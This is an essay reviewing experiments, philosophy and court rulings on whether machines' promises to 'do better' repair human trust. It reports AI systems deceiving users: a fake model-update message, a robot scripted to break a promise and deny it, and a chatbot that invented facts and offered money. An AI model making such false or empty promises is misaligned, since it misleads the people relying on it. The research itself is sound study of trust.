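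For every participant, the AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it displayed an apology, a denial, a promise, a message about a model update or no message. The researchers drafted the messages with ChatGPT. In each one, the AI acknowledged that the participant's trust had suffered, made its particular point, and hoped that the participant could trust it again. The update message announced an upgrade to the model behind the AI's decisions, and a six-second pause followed to make this look real. There was no model to upgrade, since the researchers had decided in advance when the AI would be right and wrong.

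Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each set of ten pictures. When the AI's accuracy dropped sharply, trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. At the end, people who had read the update message rated their trust about 0.7 points higher than people who had read nothing, and higher than participants had at the start.

The promise did no better than silence. The published comparisons imply that it scored about 0.04 points above silence for shapes and 0.03 below it for animals. Denial did worst. Apology came second, but it was significantly better only than denial.

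Some participants said they trusted the AI more after the promise because it seemed to be learning, or because they expected it to be able to make the change. Others thought that a promise from a machine couldn't be authentic, or pointed out that saying it would do better didn't mean that it would. One participant came to distrust the AI strongly, writing that "I assumed it was doing its best already." This objection is serious because a person who promises to do better usually means that they could have tried harder or paid more attention. If the machine was already doing its best, the promise gives no hint of what it will do differently.

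The update message did give such a hint. It reported a change, whereas the promise committed to one. Participants assumed that a newer model would be more accurate, and one said the message had removed a suspicion that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. Pareek and colleagues think the message also worked by implying a cause, since a system that needed an update must have had something wrong with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Albayram and colleagues on empty promises, in which people ranked "I promise to do better" as the least believable kind.

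The AI's accuracy had recovered in every group by the time participants gave their final ratings, so Pareek and colleagues compared a kept promise with an unannounced improvement. The result fits the later rounds of the trust game, where a kept promise made no difference to whether people passed. The result doesn't show how participants felt about the promise right after reading it.

Participants did pay attention to the AI's performance. After it labelled an easy picture correctly, the odds that they would accept its label for the next hard one were about 60% higher than after it got an easy picture wrong. Their ratings at the end are harder to justify. The AI was as accurate in the last ten pictures as in the first ten, yet people who had read about the update trusted it more than participants had at the start. Over the whole session it was right 60% of the time, and anyone who didn't know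 why its accuracy had collapsed had good reason to worry that it might happen again. A real repair would be a reason to discount the bad stretch, but the message about the update was false.

### Why the results differ

Esterwood told Hindi that the benefit of robots' trust repair in the 2025 meta-analysis was "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations did better than promises in that analysis. But its averages combine promises that people had to act on immediately with promises whose outcome they had already seen. The table compares five experiments in which some people received a promise and others received nothing.

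| Experiment | What the speaker promised | Had events tested the promise when people were measured? | Promise compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and colleagues | To return $9 every round | Not in round three; kept by round six | 58 points more passing in round three; no significant gain by round six |
| Robinette and colleagues | To be a better guide "next time", or "this time" | No | No significant gain for "next time"; a large gain for "this time" |
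| The 400-person warehouse experiment | To do better next time and get the right box | Not after the first error; already broken after the second and third | No significant gain reported |
| Esterwood and colleagues | To ask for help when needed | Never broken | Benevolence up 1.37 points; ability unchanged |
| Pareek and colleagues | To do better in future | Kept, as accuracy had recovered | No gain |

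Promises restored the most trust when people had to act on them straight away, with no new evidence about the speaker. Once people had seen several rounds or ten more pictures, their trust depended mostly on that evidence. But the lack of new evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the robot guide's "next time" was also untested and did little, and the warehouse robot's first promise, also untested, had no clear benefit. After its second error, the warehouse robot repeated a promise it had just broken. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues study this situation directly in *Robot Broken Promise?*.

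The wording probably matters. A listener can learn what to expect from "I will always return $9" and when to expect it from "this time", but learns neither from "better" alone. The promises also differ in how much control the speaker had over keeping them. The partner in the trust game could keep its promise simply by choosing to, the ground vehicle promised a way of behaving, and the warehouse robot promised a result. No experiment here varied one of these features while holding the others fixed, so we can only guess at their separate effects.

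The kind of failure also differs. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error restored people's ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence, whereas explaining a deliberate choice restored only ability. By this measure, the partner that chose to keep the $18 was the hardest case, yet its promise produced the largest measured gain. However, the 2025 experiment tested explanations, and a promise may suit a bad choice better because the listener wants to know whether the speaker will choose differently.

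Trust after a failure also depends on earlier failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked with a robot on a physical task, and their trust fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in different ways.

The severity of the failure might also matter, but the experiments provide little evidence on this. The warehouse robot's mistakes lost points, the trust game's partner cost people real dollars, and the fire carried a risk of death that everyone knew was imaginary. These settings also differ in almost every other way, so comparing promises across them can't isolate the effect of severity.

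In the trust game, the apology alone had no significant effect, and adding it to the promise didn't help either. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that the "apology" in a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks included a statement that the incident would not happen again, so promises may account for part of the effect attributed to apologies. Combining a promise with an explanation has given mixed results. In their review of earlier work, Esterwood and Robert describe a study in which a robot's promise restored trust with an explanation but not alone, while Esterwood and colleagues mention a study of ground vehicles in which the combination did not restore trust.

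A machine that says "I'll do better" after an error also shows that it has noticed the error, even if it says nothing else. Tabatabaei and colleagues found that people consistently rated robots higher when the robots showed awareness of their failures. Comparing the promise with silence therefore attributes any effect of showing awareness to the promise. A fairer comparison would be a machine that only acknowledges the error, for example by saying "That was the wrong box."

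The speakers in these experiments were scripted robots, not language models, and could not respond if someone asked what they would do differently. A chatbot can, and its answer could strengthen the promise or show that it was empty.

The script is also why the results can't support a recommendation to have machines promise more often. In each comparison between a promise and silence, the machine performed the same for both groups. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a sentence, but it means the promise carried no information. If one group trusts a machine more than another group trusts an identical machine, at least one group's trust doesn't match the machine's performance. An experiment could instead let some machines promise only after an engineer had improved them and others promise regardless. If people then trusted the first kind more, the promise would be helping them tell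 a better machine from a worse one, which it couldn't do in any of the experiments so far.

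## What happens to trust when the promise is broken

When a robot promises to do better and then fails again, the person working with it sees another mistake and also learns that the robot's statement about itself was wrong. It seems natural to expect the false statement to reduce trust more than the mistake alone would, leaving the robot worse off than if it had said nothing. One experiment supports part of that expectation, but others that should have detected the same effect did not.

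### An apology with a promise added

Nesset and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, in an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly did not match its non-verbal signals. They call this mismatch incongruence. An example would be a robot that said "left" while pointing right. They compared several versions of an apology, some with an extra element such as a warning or a promise.

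A mismatch between the robot's words and its actions lowered trust overall. Apologizing with a promise that the robot then broke lowered trust significantly compared with a general apology. Because the promise was added to an apology, this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the promise's own effect.

The drop in trust after a broken promise is relative to an apology, not to silence. If apologies helped, a broken promise could still leave people trusting the robot as much as if it had said nothing. The drop may also mean either that people who heard the promise ended up with less trust or that they had more trust before the next failure, because they believed the promise.

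The kind of failure probably matters as well. Someone who has seen a robot's words and gestures conflict already has a reason to doubt what it says, including its promises. A warehouse robot that gets the wrong box gives no such reason, so a broken promise might damage trust less in that case.

### Three failures in a row

If people punish a robot for breaking its promise, and not only for failing, the punishment should show up when the robot repeatedly promises to do better and fails. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, had participants work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to *Robot* (2023), a news release from the University of Michigan School of Information.

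After repeated mistakes, none of the replies fully restored ratings of the robot's overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored ratings of its benevolence about equally well. Denials did worst on every measure.

Participants gave the robot lower ratings than they might have, which is a long way from refusing to work with it, so Robert overstated the results when he told the university that they support the adage "three strikes and you're out". A robot that has failed three times has also proved less reliable than people first thought. If a sentence from the robot had fully restored ratings of its ability, those ratings would have been too high.

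The results also provide some evidence against a special penalty for broken promises. By the third mistake, the promising robot had broken its word twice, yet apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, even on integrity. An explanation commits the robot to nothing, so if participants had been punishing the broken promise itself, they should have rated the robot that promised as less honest than the one that explained. But the 240 participants were divided among at least four groups, which makes 60 per group at most, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

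Everyone in this experiment who heard the robot promise to do better then saw it fail again. The design therefore can't show how much trust a robot would regain by keeping its promise, or how much of the damage came from the broken promise rather than from the three failures. The University of Michigan School of Information quotes Esterwood as warning that a robot that tries to repair trust before mastering its task may lose that trust for good. To test this, researchers would have to let the robot work well for some time after its last failure and see whether trust returned. Pareek and colleagues did let an AI improve after promising to, but their AI never broke the promise.

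Esterwood also said that a robot that has learned from its mistake may never get the chance to show it. Robert added that workers may find ways to avoid a robot they have given up on, do their own jobs worse as a result, and possibly be fired.

Esterwood and Robert's 2022 experiment on attitudes towards robots used the warehouse task. Participants rated their trust just before and just after each of the three wrong boxes. One of the five groups of 20 worked with a robot that never spoke. With each error, trust in this silent robot fell about one point more than trust in a robot that made no errors (1.08, 0.93 and 1.00 points).

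On average, what the robot said made no significant difference among the five groups after any of the three errors. Liking or disliking robots no longer affected how people responded to the replies after the third error, by which time the robot that made promises had broken its word twice.

After the second error, the robot in the promise group repeated the promise it had just broken. Participants who liked the idea of working with robots lost less trust than similar people whose robot stayed silent. For those who didn't like the idea, the repeated promise was possibly the worst of the five responses.

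Esterwood and Robert had instead predicted that every reply would get weaker with each failure. To explain their results, they suggest that people are still deciding how far to trust the robot at the first error, have made up their minds by the second and start reconsidering at the third. That may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The difference between the promise and silence was only just significant (p = 0.049), with only 20 people in each group. They also counted any rise in trust after an error as no change, so their analysis could not detect when a promise left someone trusting the robot more than before.

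### A robot that broke its word on purpose

A participant in the warehouse could blame the broken promise on clumsiness. The robot in *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) promised something it could easily have done, and then did the opposite.

In their experiment, 82 people played a tablet game against a small humanoid NAO robot introduced as Echo. Over ten one-minute rounds, both players shot at asteroids for points. Occasionally one of them received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's ship for 15 seconds. Blasting earned participants about 90 points on average, compared with 58 for freezing, so the main reason to freeze was to annoy the opponent.

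Before the third round, Echo said that it was in both players' interests not to freeze each other and added, "I promise I won't immobilize you." It froze the participant during that round. With half the participants, it claimed to have made a mistake ("Oh no! I hit the wrong button!"), and with the other half it celebrated ("Yes! You're immobilized!"). After the round, it either apologised or denied having done it, which made four groups of 20 or 21 people.

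In round four the participants got a power-up of their own. When Echo had claimed to have made a mistake and then apologised, 14% of participants froze it, compared with 60% when it had celebrated and then denied everything. In the other two groups, 29% and 30% froze it. Some participants said they wanted revenge, and one wrote of wanting to get Echo back "for lying to me".

By the participants' later power-ups, in rounds six and nine, retaliation no longer differed between a claimed mistake and a celebration. After the game, the group that had retaliated most did not rate Echo significantly less trustworthy than the other groups did. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was an immediate reaction, while the questionnaire gave people time to think. Of the 82 participants, 50 never froze Echo, and 11 froze it at every opportunity.

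Twenty participants felt that they had made Echo a promise in return, and several had said so aloud during the game. Although Echo broke its promise, 90% of them never froze it, compared with 52% of the other participants, and they trusted it more. Sebo and colleagues think these may have been trusting people who make promises easily and keep them.

Every participant heard the promise and saw Echo break it, so the experiment cannot show how many would have retaliated against a robot that froze them without promising anything. Being frozen by an opponent that then gloats might be enough to provoke retaliation. Echo also made its promise before it had done anything wrong, so it was not a promise to improve.

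Both of Echo's apologies, on the other hand, ended with a promise of improvement, "It won't happen again", and neither denial included anything similar. Overall, 22% of the participants who heard an apology froze Echo in round four, against 44% of those who heard a denial. The new promise, made just after Echo had broken another one, may explain part of that gap. If so, a robot that has broken a promise can still gain something by making another, at least for one round. Echo kept this promise in round eight, when it had another power-up and chose to blast the asteroids.

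### When a fault of ability becomes a fault of integrity

Echo did the same thing to everyone, but what it said about its action strongly affected how many people retaliated in round four. When it claimed to have made a mistake, 21% froze it, and when it celebrated, 45% did. The claimed mistake suggested a lack of competence, and the celebration a lack of integrity. A broken promise can therefore count as either kind of fault, depending on how the listener explains it.

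The difference matters because people weigh evidence about skill and honesty differently. Sebo and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people give more weight to good performance than bad when judging competence, but more weight to bad behaviour than good when judging integrity. In their example, a mathematician who has solved a hard problem is not mocked for a slip in simple addition. A student who cheats in one exam, however, is remembered for cheating despite taking all the others honestly. Dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, so honest behaviour is weak evidence of integrity.

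With the warehouse robot, this means a second failure can do more harm than the first. The first wrong box is evidence about the robot's skill, and a run of correct boxes can outweigh it. If the robot then promises to pick the right box and picks another wrong one, the participant has to explain both the error and the promise. Perhaps somebody adjusted the robot but not enough, or the robot misjudged its own ability. Neither of these is dishonest. But perhaps the robot made the promise when nothing had changed, or the people who built it knew this and let it promise anyway. Then the fault is dishonesty, and further correct boxes will do little to repair the damage.

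A single wrong box fits all of these explanations, but repetition favours the less innocent ones. After one broken promise, the participant can suppose that the robot was too optimistic. If it repeats the promise after box six and again after box nine, it has not taken its own record into account, whereas an honest speaker who had been wrong twice would have been more cautious. The third promise is therefore harder to excuse than the first, although the error that prompts it is no worse.

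People also have to take the promise seriously before any of this can happen. Someone who hears it as a recording, like an announcement apologising for a late train, learns from the second failure only that the machine is still faulty. The participants who played against Echo did not generally take it that way. On average, they rated their agreement that Echo had lied to them at 5.56 out of 7, and those who agreed more strongly trusted it less. The average was still 5.05 among participants who heard Echo say it had pressed the wrong button and apologise. It was highest, at 6.50, among those who heard Echo celebrate and then apologise with the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did."

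A robot that always blamed its failures on a lack of skill would often keep more trust than one that admitted to a deliberate choice, whatever the real cause. Sebo and colleagues warn against designing robots this way, because it would mislead people about the robot's abilities and aims.

### A worked example

Losing some trust after a broken promise is reasonable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system has failed, and the listener thinks it either has been fixed and will get 5% of tasks wrong, or is unchanged and will get 40% wrong. The listener puts the chance that it has been fixed at 30% without a promise and 70% with one. If the system then fails on the next task, that chance should fall to about 5% without a promise and 23% with one. The drop is larger after a promise, 47 percentage points instead of 25, but the listener still has more confidence in the system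 than if it had made no promise.

An unchanged system is eight times as likely to fail as a fixed one (40% versus 5%), so a failure divides the odds that the system is fixed by eight, whether or not it made a promise. The odds fall from 7:3 to 7:24 (a probability of about 23%) if it made a promise, and from 3:7 to 3:56 (about 5%) if it didn't.

| | With a promise | Without a promise |
|---|---|---|
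| Chance that the system is fixed, before the new failure | 70% | 30% |
| Expected error rate, before the new failure | 15.5% | 29.5% |
| Chance that the system is fixed, after the new failure | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Expected error rate, after the new failure | 32.1% | 38.2% |

After the failure, the expected error rate rises by 16.6 points for the listener who heard the promise and by 8.7 points for the listener who didn't. The listener who heard the promise still expects fewer errors, because the promise multiplied the odds of a fix by about 5.4 and the failure did not change that factor. A researcher who measured only the change in trust would wrongly conclude that the promise had backfired. More failures would bring the two listeners' expectations closer together but never reverse their order.

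This is why the two readings of Nesset and colleagues' result are so different. If the promise worked at first, that is enough to explain a steeper fall in trust, but not why trust would end lower. The obvious possible explanation for the lower trust is that the listener stops believing what the system says.

If the listener decides after the second failure that the promise was worthless and ignores it, their estimated chance of a fix drops to 5.1% and the expected error rate rises to 38.2%, the same as if the system had said nothing. Trust falls below that level only if the listener counts the promise against the system, for instance by reasoning that a company that programs its machines to make empty promises is less likely to fix anything than one whose machines make no promises. If that halves the odds of a fix, the expected error rate rises to 39.1%. The increase is less than one point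 because the listener was already almost sure that nothing had changed.

A large extra loss of trust would therefore have to appear somewhere other than in the number of errors people expect, such as in how they treat the next thing the system says. Suppose an engineer now really does fix the system, and the system announces this. A listener who has never heard it make a false promise might give the announcement the same weight as before, which raises their estimate of the chance of a fix from 5.1% to 22.6%. Three correct results in a row would then convince that listener that a fix is more likely than not. A listener who no longer believes the system ignores the announcement, stays at 5.1%, and needs seven correct results in a row. Something like this happened in the trust game, where Schweitzer and colleagues found that earlier lies removed most of the effect of a later promise.

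The example also assumes that the promise raises people's estimate of the chance of a fix from 30% to 70%, which is generous. Participants in Pareek and colleagues' experiment were sceptical that an AI could make promises at all, and Albayram, Jensen and colleagues (2020) studied empty promises by automated systems in *Investigating the Effects of (Empty) Promises on Human-Automation Interaction and Trust Repair*. Breaking a promise that few people believe does little extra damage to trust. If the promise raises a doubtful listener's estimate only from 30% to 35%, another failure raises the error rate they expect by 10.0 points, compared with 8.7 without the promise.

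People's initial expectations matter too. Someone who likes robots might be 90% sure of a fix after hearing the promise, and would still think a fix slightly more likely than not (53%) after another failure. This may partly explain why people who liked robots in Esterwood and Robert's experiment lost less trust when the robot repeated its broken promise. They may have been reasoning sensibly from optimistic expectations, without trying to protect their opinion of robots.

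These calculations treat trust only as an estimate of how often the system will fail. People gave up points to freeze Echo in retaliation, which shows that they care about more than the failure rate. The example can show which losses of trust follow from the evidence alone, but not how people will feel about being let down.

### How little the claim of a collapse rests on

It is well established that people trust a robot less after repeated failures. The evidence that a broken promise reduces trust more than another reply would have comes mainly from Nesset and colleagues' comparison with a general apology. The two Michigan experiments do not support this claim, because promises did about as well as apologies and explanations in both, and about as well as silence in the 2022 experiment. Sebo and colleagues' experiment had no group without a promise for comparison. None of these experiments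 found that, on average, people trusted a robot less after a broken promise than if it had said nothing.

*Broken Trust* is the closest thing to a repeat of Nesset and colleagues' study, with a human actor in the robot's place. Trust fell significantly when the human's words and signals did not match, so the damage from this kind of failure isn't limited to robots. That helps in understanding the failure but doesn't confirm the result about a robot's broken promise. The doctoral thesis *Building and breaking trust* describes two studies of repeated incongruence, one with a robot and one with a human actor. These appear to be the same two experiments. If so, they come from one research group and are not independent checks on each other.

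More recent work has mostly studied other questions. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* covered both moral and performance failures, so it would have suited a comparison between a broken promise and an ordinary error. It tested an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation and silence, but no promise. The 2025 meta-analysis that Hindi summarises compared replies with silence, and none of its three main findings concerns what happens after a robot breaks a promise.

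Tabatabaei and colleagues found in 2026 that repeated failures of one kind reduce trust less than failures of different kinds, which is indirect evidence about broken promises. Perhaps people learn to expect a familiar fault. A promise to fix that fault might undo this advantage, because people would stop expecting it and be surprised when it happened again. An experiment could test this by having a robot promise not to repeat one particular mistake, and then make either that mistake or a different one.

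## Who is promising when a machine promises

The players who froze Echo in revenge were punishing a robot for a promise and a betrayal that researchers had scripted. Whether they picked the right target depends on who the promisor was. The promisor is the party that a promise binds and that others can blame for breaking it. It may be the machine itself, or the company that makes or runs the machine, if the machine is speaking for that company. Or perhaps nobody has promised anything, and the words only look like a promise.

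### The machine itself

The argument that the machine itself is promising begins with how people treat it. Michael and Salice (2014), in *(How) Can robots make commitments?*, discuss designing robots that make commitments, are motivated to honour them and expect the same of others. They call their approach pragmatic and set it out more fully in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (2016).

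A commitment in the strict sense links two agents and an action. For example, Susie has to pick up the kids from school because she assured Jennifer that she would, Jennifer acknowledged it, and both of them know this. A sense of commitment requires much less, only that someone has a goal that depends on another party's help and expects the help for that reason. Two factory workers who have smoked together every afternoon for years may never have agreed to do so, but if one of them doesn't turn up, she will probably feel that she owes the other an explanation.

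Michael and Salice themselves raise the objection that robots can't commit. Someone who keeps a commitment resists a tempting alternative, but a robot always takes the option that its program ranks highest. If its programmers ranked "do what you said you would do" at the top, the robot would keep its word, but it would be unclear whether it did so because of the commitment or only because of the ranking.

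They leave this question open and point out that people feel and act as though a commitment existed even when they would deny that there is one. A man who picks up a ball while tidying may feel obliged to play fetch because his dog has come running over. A man whose phone dies when he needs the address of a party may get angry, as though the phone had betrayed him. So an engineer can aim for robots that people treat as committed without settling whether the robots really are.

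That is a sensible aim if a person has to rely on a robot to lift the other end of a heavy table, and it helps explain why people took revenge on Echo. But it doesn't make the robot a promisor. Once the man with the dead phone calms down, he probably won't think the phone owes him an apology.

A defender of the machine could point to its behavior as well as the listener's feelings. A machine that records its assurances, lets them govern what it does later and responds to complaints would behave much like someone who takes promises seriously. But it would still be hard to hold the machine responsible. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes an argument by Butlin and Viebahn about whether chatbots can make assertions. If sanctions are what hold a speaker to its assertions, then hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and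 losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can rate a chatbot as less credible, and developers can feed those ratings back into it, but Butlin and Viebahn think that nothing is good or bad for a system with no interests of its own.

The argument seems to apply to promises too. Michael and Salice list what keeps people to their commitments, including penalties in contracts, the wish to keep a good reputation and the guilt people expect to feel. The warehouse robot's owner would pay any penalty for it. The objection would not apply to a machine with interests that a loss of standing could damage, so it rules out the warehouse robot much more firmly than it rules out every possible machine.

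### The company behind it

Companies already make promises through people who aren't bound by them, so if a machine can't be blamed for breaking its promise, a company is the natural candidate. Philip Nickel argued in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) that law or convention can assign responsibility for a machine's speech in this way, by treating the machine as a proxy. He thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and wrote that responsibility would lie with persons or companies, or with nobody.

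Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, develop the idea by starting with people who speak for others. A woman who announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station isn't approving it herself, and may have voted against it. A tax collector who writes to a taxpayer about an unpaid $198 makes an assertion, a request and a warning in the name of the State of Missouri. He can do this without the layers of intention that philosophers usually require of a speaker, as long as the state has authorised him and he stays within what it is already committed to.

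Green and Michel then consider machines in the collector's role. They think an automatic system that photographs speeding cars and posts out fines only signals, as a doorbell does. They contrast this with an imaginary police robot that patrols a motorway, asks drivers for their reasons and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that the best explanation of this robot's behaviour is that it has beliefs and objectives. Having an objective requires less than having an intention, because someone can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it, and Green and Michel think that a system without consciousness could have objectives. They conclude that the robot performs speech acts on the police department's behalf. They claim only that such machines are technologically possible, not that anyone had built one.

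If the company is the promisor, its intentions decide whether the promise is sincere. Searle's requirement that the speaker intend to do the act, which a scripted robot can't meet, then applies to the company. "I'll do better next time" would be sincere if the company meant to improve the robot. A manufacturer that sold a robot programmed to make certain errors, and to make the same promise after each one, would be promising insincerely.

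Green and Michel doubt that their account extends to every speech act. They mention apologising and sympathising, which are sincere only if the speaker feels regret or sympathy, so a machine that can't feel anything can't do either sincerely. They don't say whether promising has the same problem. It probably doesn't, because a sincere promise requires an intention, and they class intentions with plans and objectives, which needn't involve feeling. Their police robot could presumably promise a driver, on the department's behalf, to cancel the fine if he produced a certain document.

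Promises of improvement are more awkward, partly because they often come inside an apology. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components of an apology, including reform, the expressed resolve to improve and not repeat the offence. People can sincerely resolve to do better without remorse, so doubts about the sincerity of a machine's apology need not extend to its promise to improve. A plumber who brings the wrong washer can decide to check the size next time without feeling much about the mistake.

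A more serious difficulty is that when a chatbot says it will be more careful, the company has often made no commitment for it to express. The tax letter works because the state is already committed to collecting the tax. The word "I" is also a problem. The woman who speaks for the council says that the council approves, whereas the robot says that it will do better itself. Nobody can promise another party's acts, so the company's promise has to mean that the company will make sure the robot does better. A company can keep that promise, though it isn't quite what the listener heard.

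### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr thinks the company is the wrong promisor for a different reason. He starts from the responsibility gap, a situation in which people would normally hold someone responsible but no candidate fits. Andreas Matthias introduced the concept in 2004 with the example of a lift that learns traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

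Löhr finds a similar gap in speech. He imagines a home assistant, "Alexa 2.0", that keeps learning from its owner after it is sold. It gives a user in Amsterdam a film's starting time in Hong Kong and then says, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." Löhr accepts that the company is responsible for some of what the assistant does. If the user orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But if the assistant fails to turn on the oven at six, and a technician finds that it is working as the manual described because it is still learning, Amazon has done nothing wrong.

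But promises create obligations to particular people. If Löhr promises to mow a neighbour's lawn, he owes it to that neighbour, not to the town. People have no words for what a chatbot does except "promised", "said" and "apologised", and these words imply obligations. So he sees a dilemma. Either we extend responsibility to the chatbot, or we conclude that chatbots don't really speak and that we have no language for what they do. He prefers to extend responsibility.

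There is some evidence that people treat machines this way. Green and Michel cite experiments by Markus Kneer in which people were willing to say that a machine had lied and acted immorally. Echo's opponents mostly agreed that it had lied to them. But these findings only show how people react, and people can direct their reactions at the wrong target.

The dilemma also seems less strict than Löhr presents it. People say that a signpost "tells" them where to go without thinking it owes them anything. Green and Michel's notion of signalling already covers machines that convey information in words without performing a speech act, so we have some language for what a chatbot does if it doesn't promise.

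Löhr's example also weakens his argument when the promise is to improve. The imaginary manual says that the assistant will adapt to its owner within a year or so, and that dissatisfied owners can return it. Löhr grants that if the errors continue long after the assistant should have learned, Amazon is liable for a defective product, which he calls "essentially a broken promise". So Amazon itself promised the improvement in the manual. The assistant's own sentence about the film leaves a gap only while the assistant is still learning. Amazon could close much of that gap by not selling an assistant that promises to stop making errors when the manual warns that they will continue.

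### Nobody

If the machine can't take on an obligation and the company never meant to, it is natural to conclude that nobody has promised. Löhr quotes van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, who argue that ChatGPT can't even make assertions, because it can't take responsibility for what it says. Promising requires taking at least as much responsibility as asserting does. Green and Michel point out that a man who says "I promise to visit you" in his sleep has made no promise. Some of the participants who called an AI's promise inauthentic may have reasoned similarly.

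This view is too convenient for the company. The machine's statement restores some trust, and the company profits from it, but when the machine fails again, the view implies that no promise was broken.

A company can wrong people with words without promising anything. Green and Michel give the example of a tree frog whose bright skin signals that it is poisonous. A mutant with the same colours but no poison gives the same signal falsely. "I'll do better next time" may likewise signal to a user that something will change. If nothing will, the company that had the machine say it has misled the user, whether or not the sentence was a promise.

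A company that has only given users a false impression can correct it by telling them that the assistant doesn't learn from its mistakes. But if the company has made a promise, telling them this doesn't release it, because only the person who received the promise can do that.

### Replacement, copies and changed settings

Suppose an assistant promises to be more careful with dates, and the company replaces it with a new version before the user's next request. If the old version made the promise, the promisor no longer exists, and the new version has promised nothing. One of the two agents in Michael and Salice's strict definition of commitment is then missing. A commitment in their looser sense may well survive, since the user sees the same name on the screen and still expects the same care. If the company made the promise, the promisor still exists, and it may even have kept the promise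 by replacing the assistant, if the new version handles dates better. It would be odd to say that the promise lapsed just when somebody fulfilled it, so this case favours treating the company as the promisor. If nobody promised, the new version has nothing to inherit, but the company still has to correct any false impression that the old one left.

The promisor is even harder to identify when the machine has many copies. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model are running, and one tells Anna it will keep its answers shorter while another tells Ben it will go into more detail. If the promisor is the copy in Anna's conversation, it may never talk to her again, and then it has no chance to keep its promise. If the promisor is the model that all the copies run, it owes Anna shorter answers and Ben more detailed ones. It can keep both promises only if each copy can find out whom it is talking to and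 what an earlier copy told that person. The company decides whether such a record exists. The company is like a firm with many people answering the phones, which has to tell the others when one of them promises a customer something.

Suppose the promise was to check the user's time zone before giving a time, but the operator, the business that offers the assistant to the public, switches off the assistant's access to the user's location, so it can no longer do the check. People don't normally blame someone whom a third party has prevented from keeping a promise, so if the machine is the promisor, the user's complaint is against a party that couldn't help it. If the operator is the promisor, it broke its own promise by switching off the access. It may have had a good reason, such as privacy, but it still owes the user an explanation, just as someone who misses drinks with a friend to help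 an injured cyclist owes the friend one.

These cases are all evidence that the machine is not the one making the promise. They are evidence that the company is making it only if the company made a promise at all, and it may not have known that its chatbot was making any.

### A promise the operator never knew about

On Green and Michel's account, a proxy speaks for its principal only within the principal's commitments. A Missouri tax collector who invented a tax holiday wouldn't commit the state to one, and a chatbot that invents a commitment doesn't commit its operator. So on their account it is fairly clear that the company has made no promise, and unless the machine can promise in its own right, there is no promise at all.

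The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). A man named Liang had asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and said he would get 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

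The court held that an AI has no legal standing to declare an intention, and that the company hadn't used the model to convey one. It also thought that a user couldn't reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), published in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives another reason: no evidence showed that the company had ever said it would be bound by the chatbot's output. Liang's claim for being misled also failed because the court found no fault by the company and no proven loss.

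The reasoning fits a chatbot that improvises an offer of money. It fits the warehouse robot badly, because a person chose the words "I'll do better next time" and had the robot say them after every error. A manufacturer that did this would be using the robot to convey something, and could hardly claim not to have known. A company whose chatbot often says that it will be more careful falls between these cases. The company may not have written the sentence, but it can't easily plead ignorance once it has read enough conversations to know that the chatbot often says this and has done nothing about it.

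### What the Air Canada ruling decided

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's words concerns a wrong answer about fares. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the rule that passengers couldn't claim after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but didn't get the refund.

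In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave inaccurate information, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on it. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

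Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

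So the ruling is some evidence that the law does not treat the machine as the responsible party, and other legal developments support the same conclusion. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German appeal court also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party after it falsely described two doctors as specialists, though the court allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper notes that neither the Canadian nor the German decision came from a high-level court. California passed a law in 2025 that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, places responsibility on the people and organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

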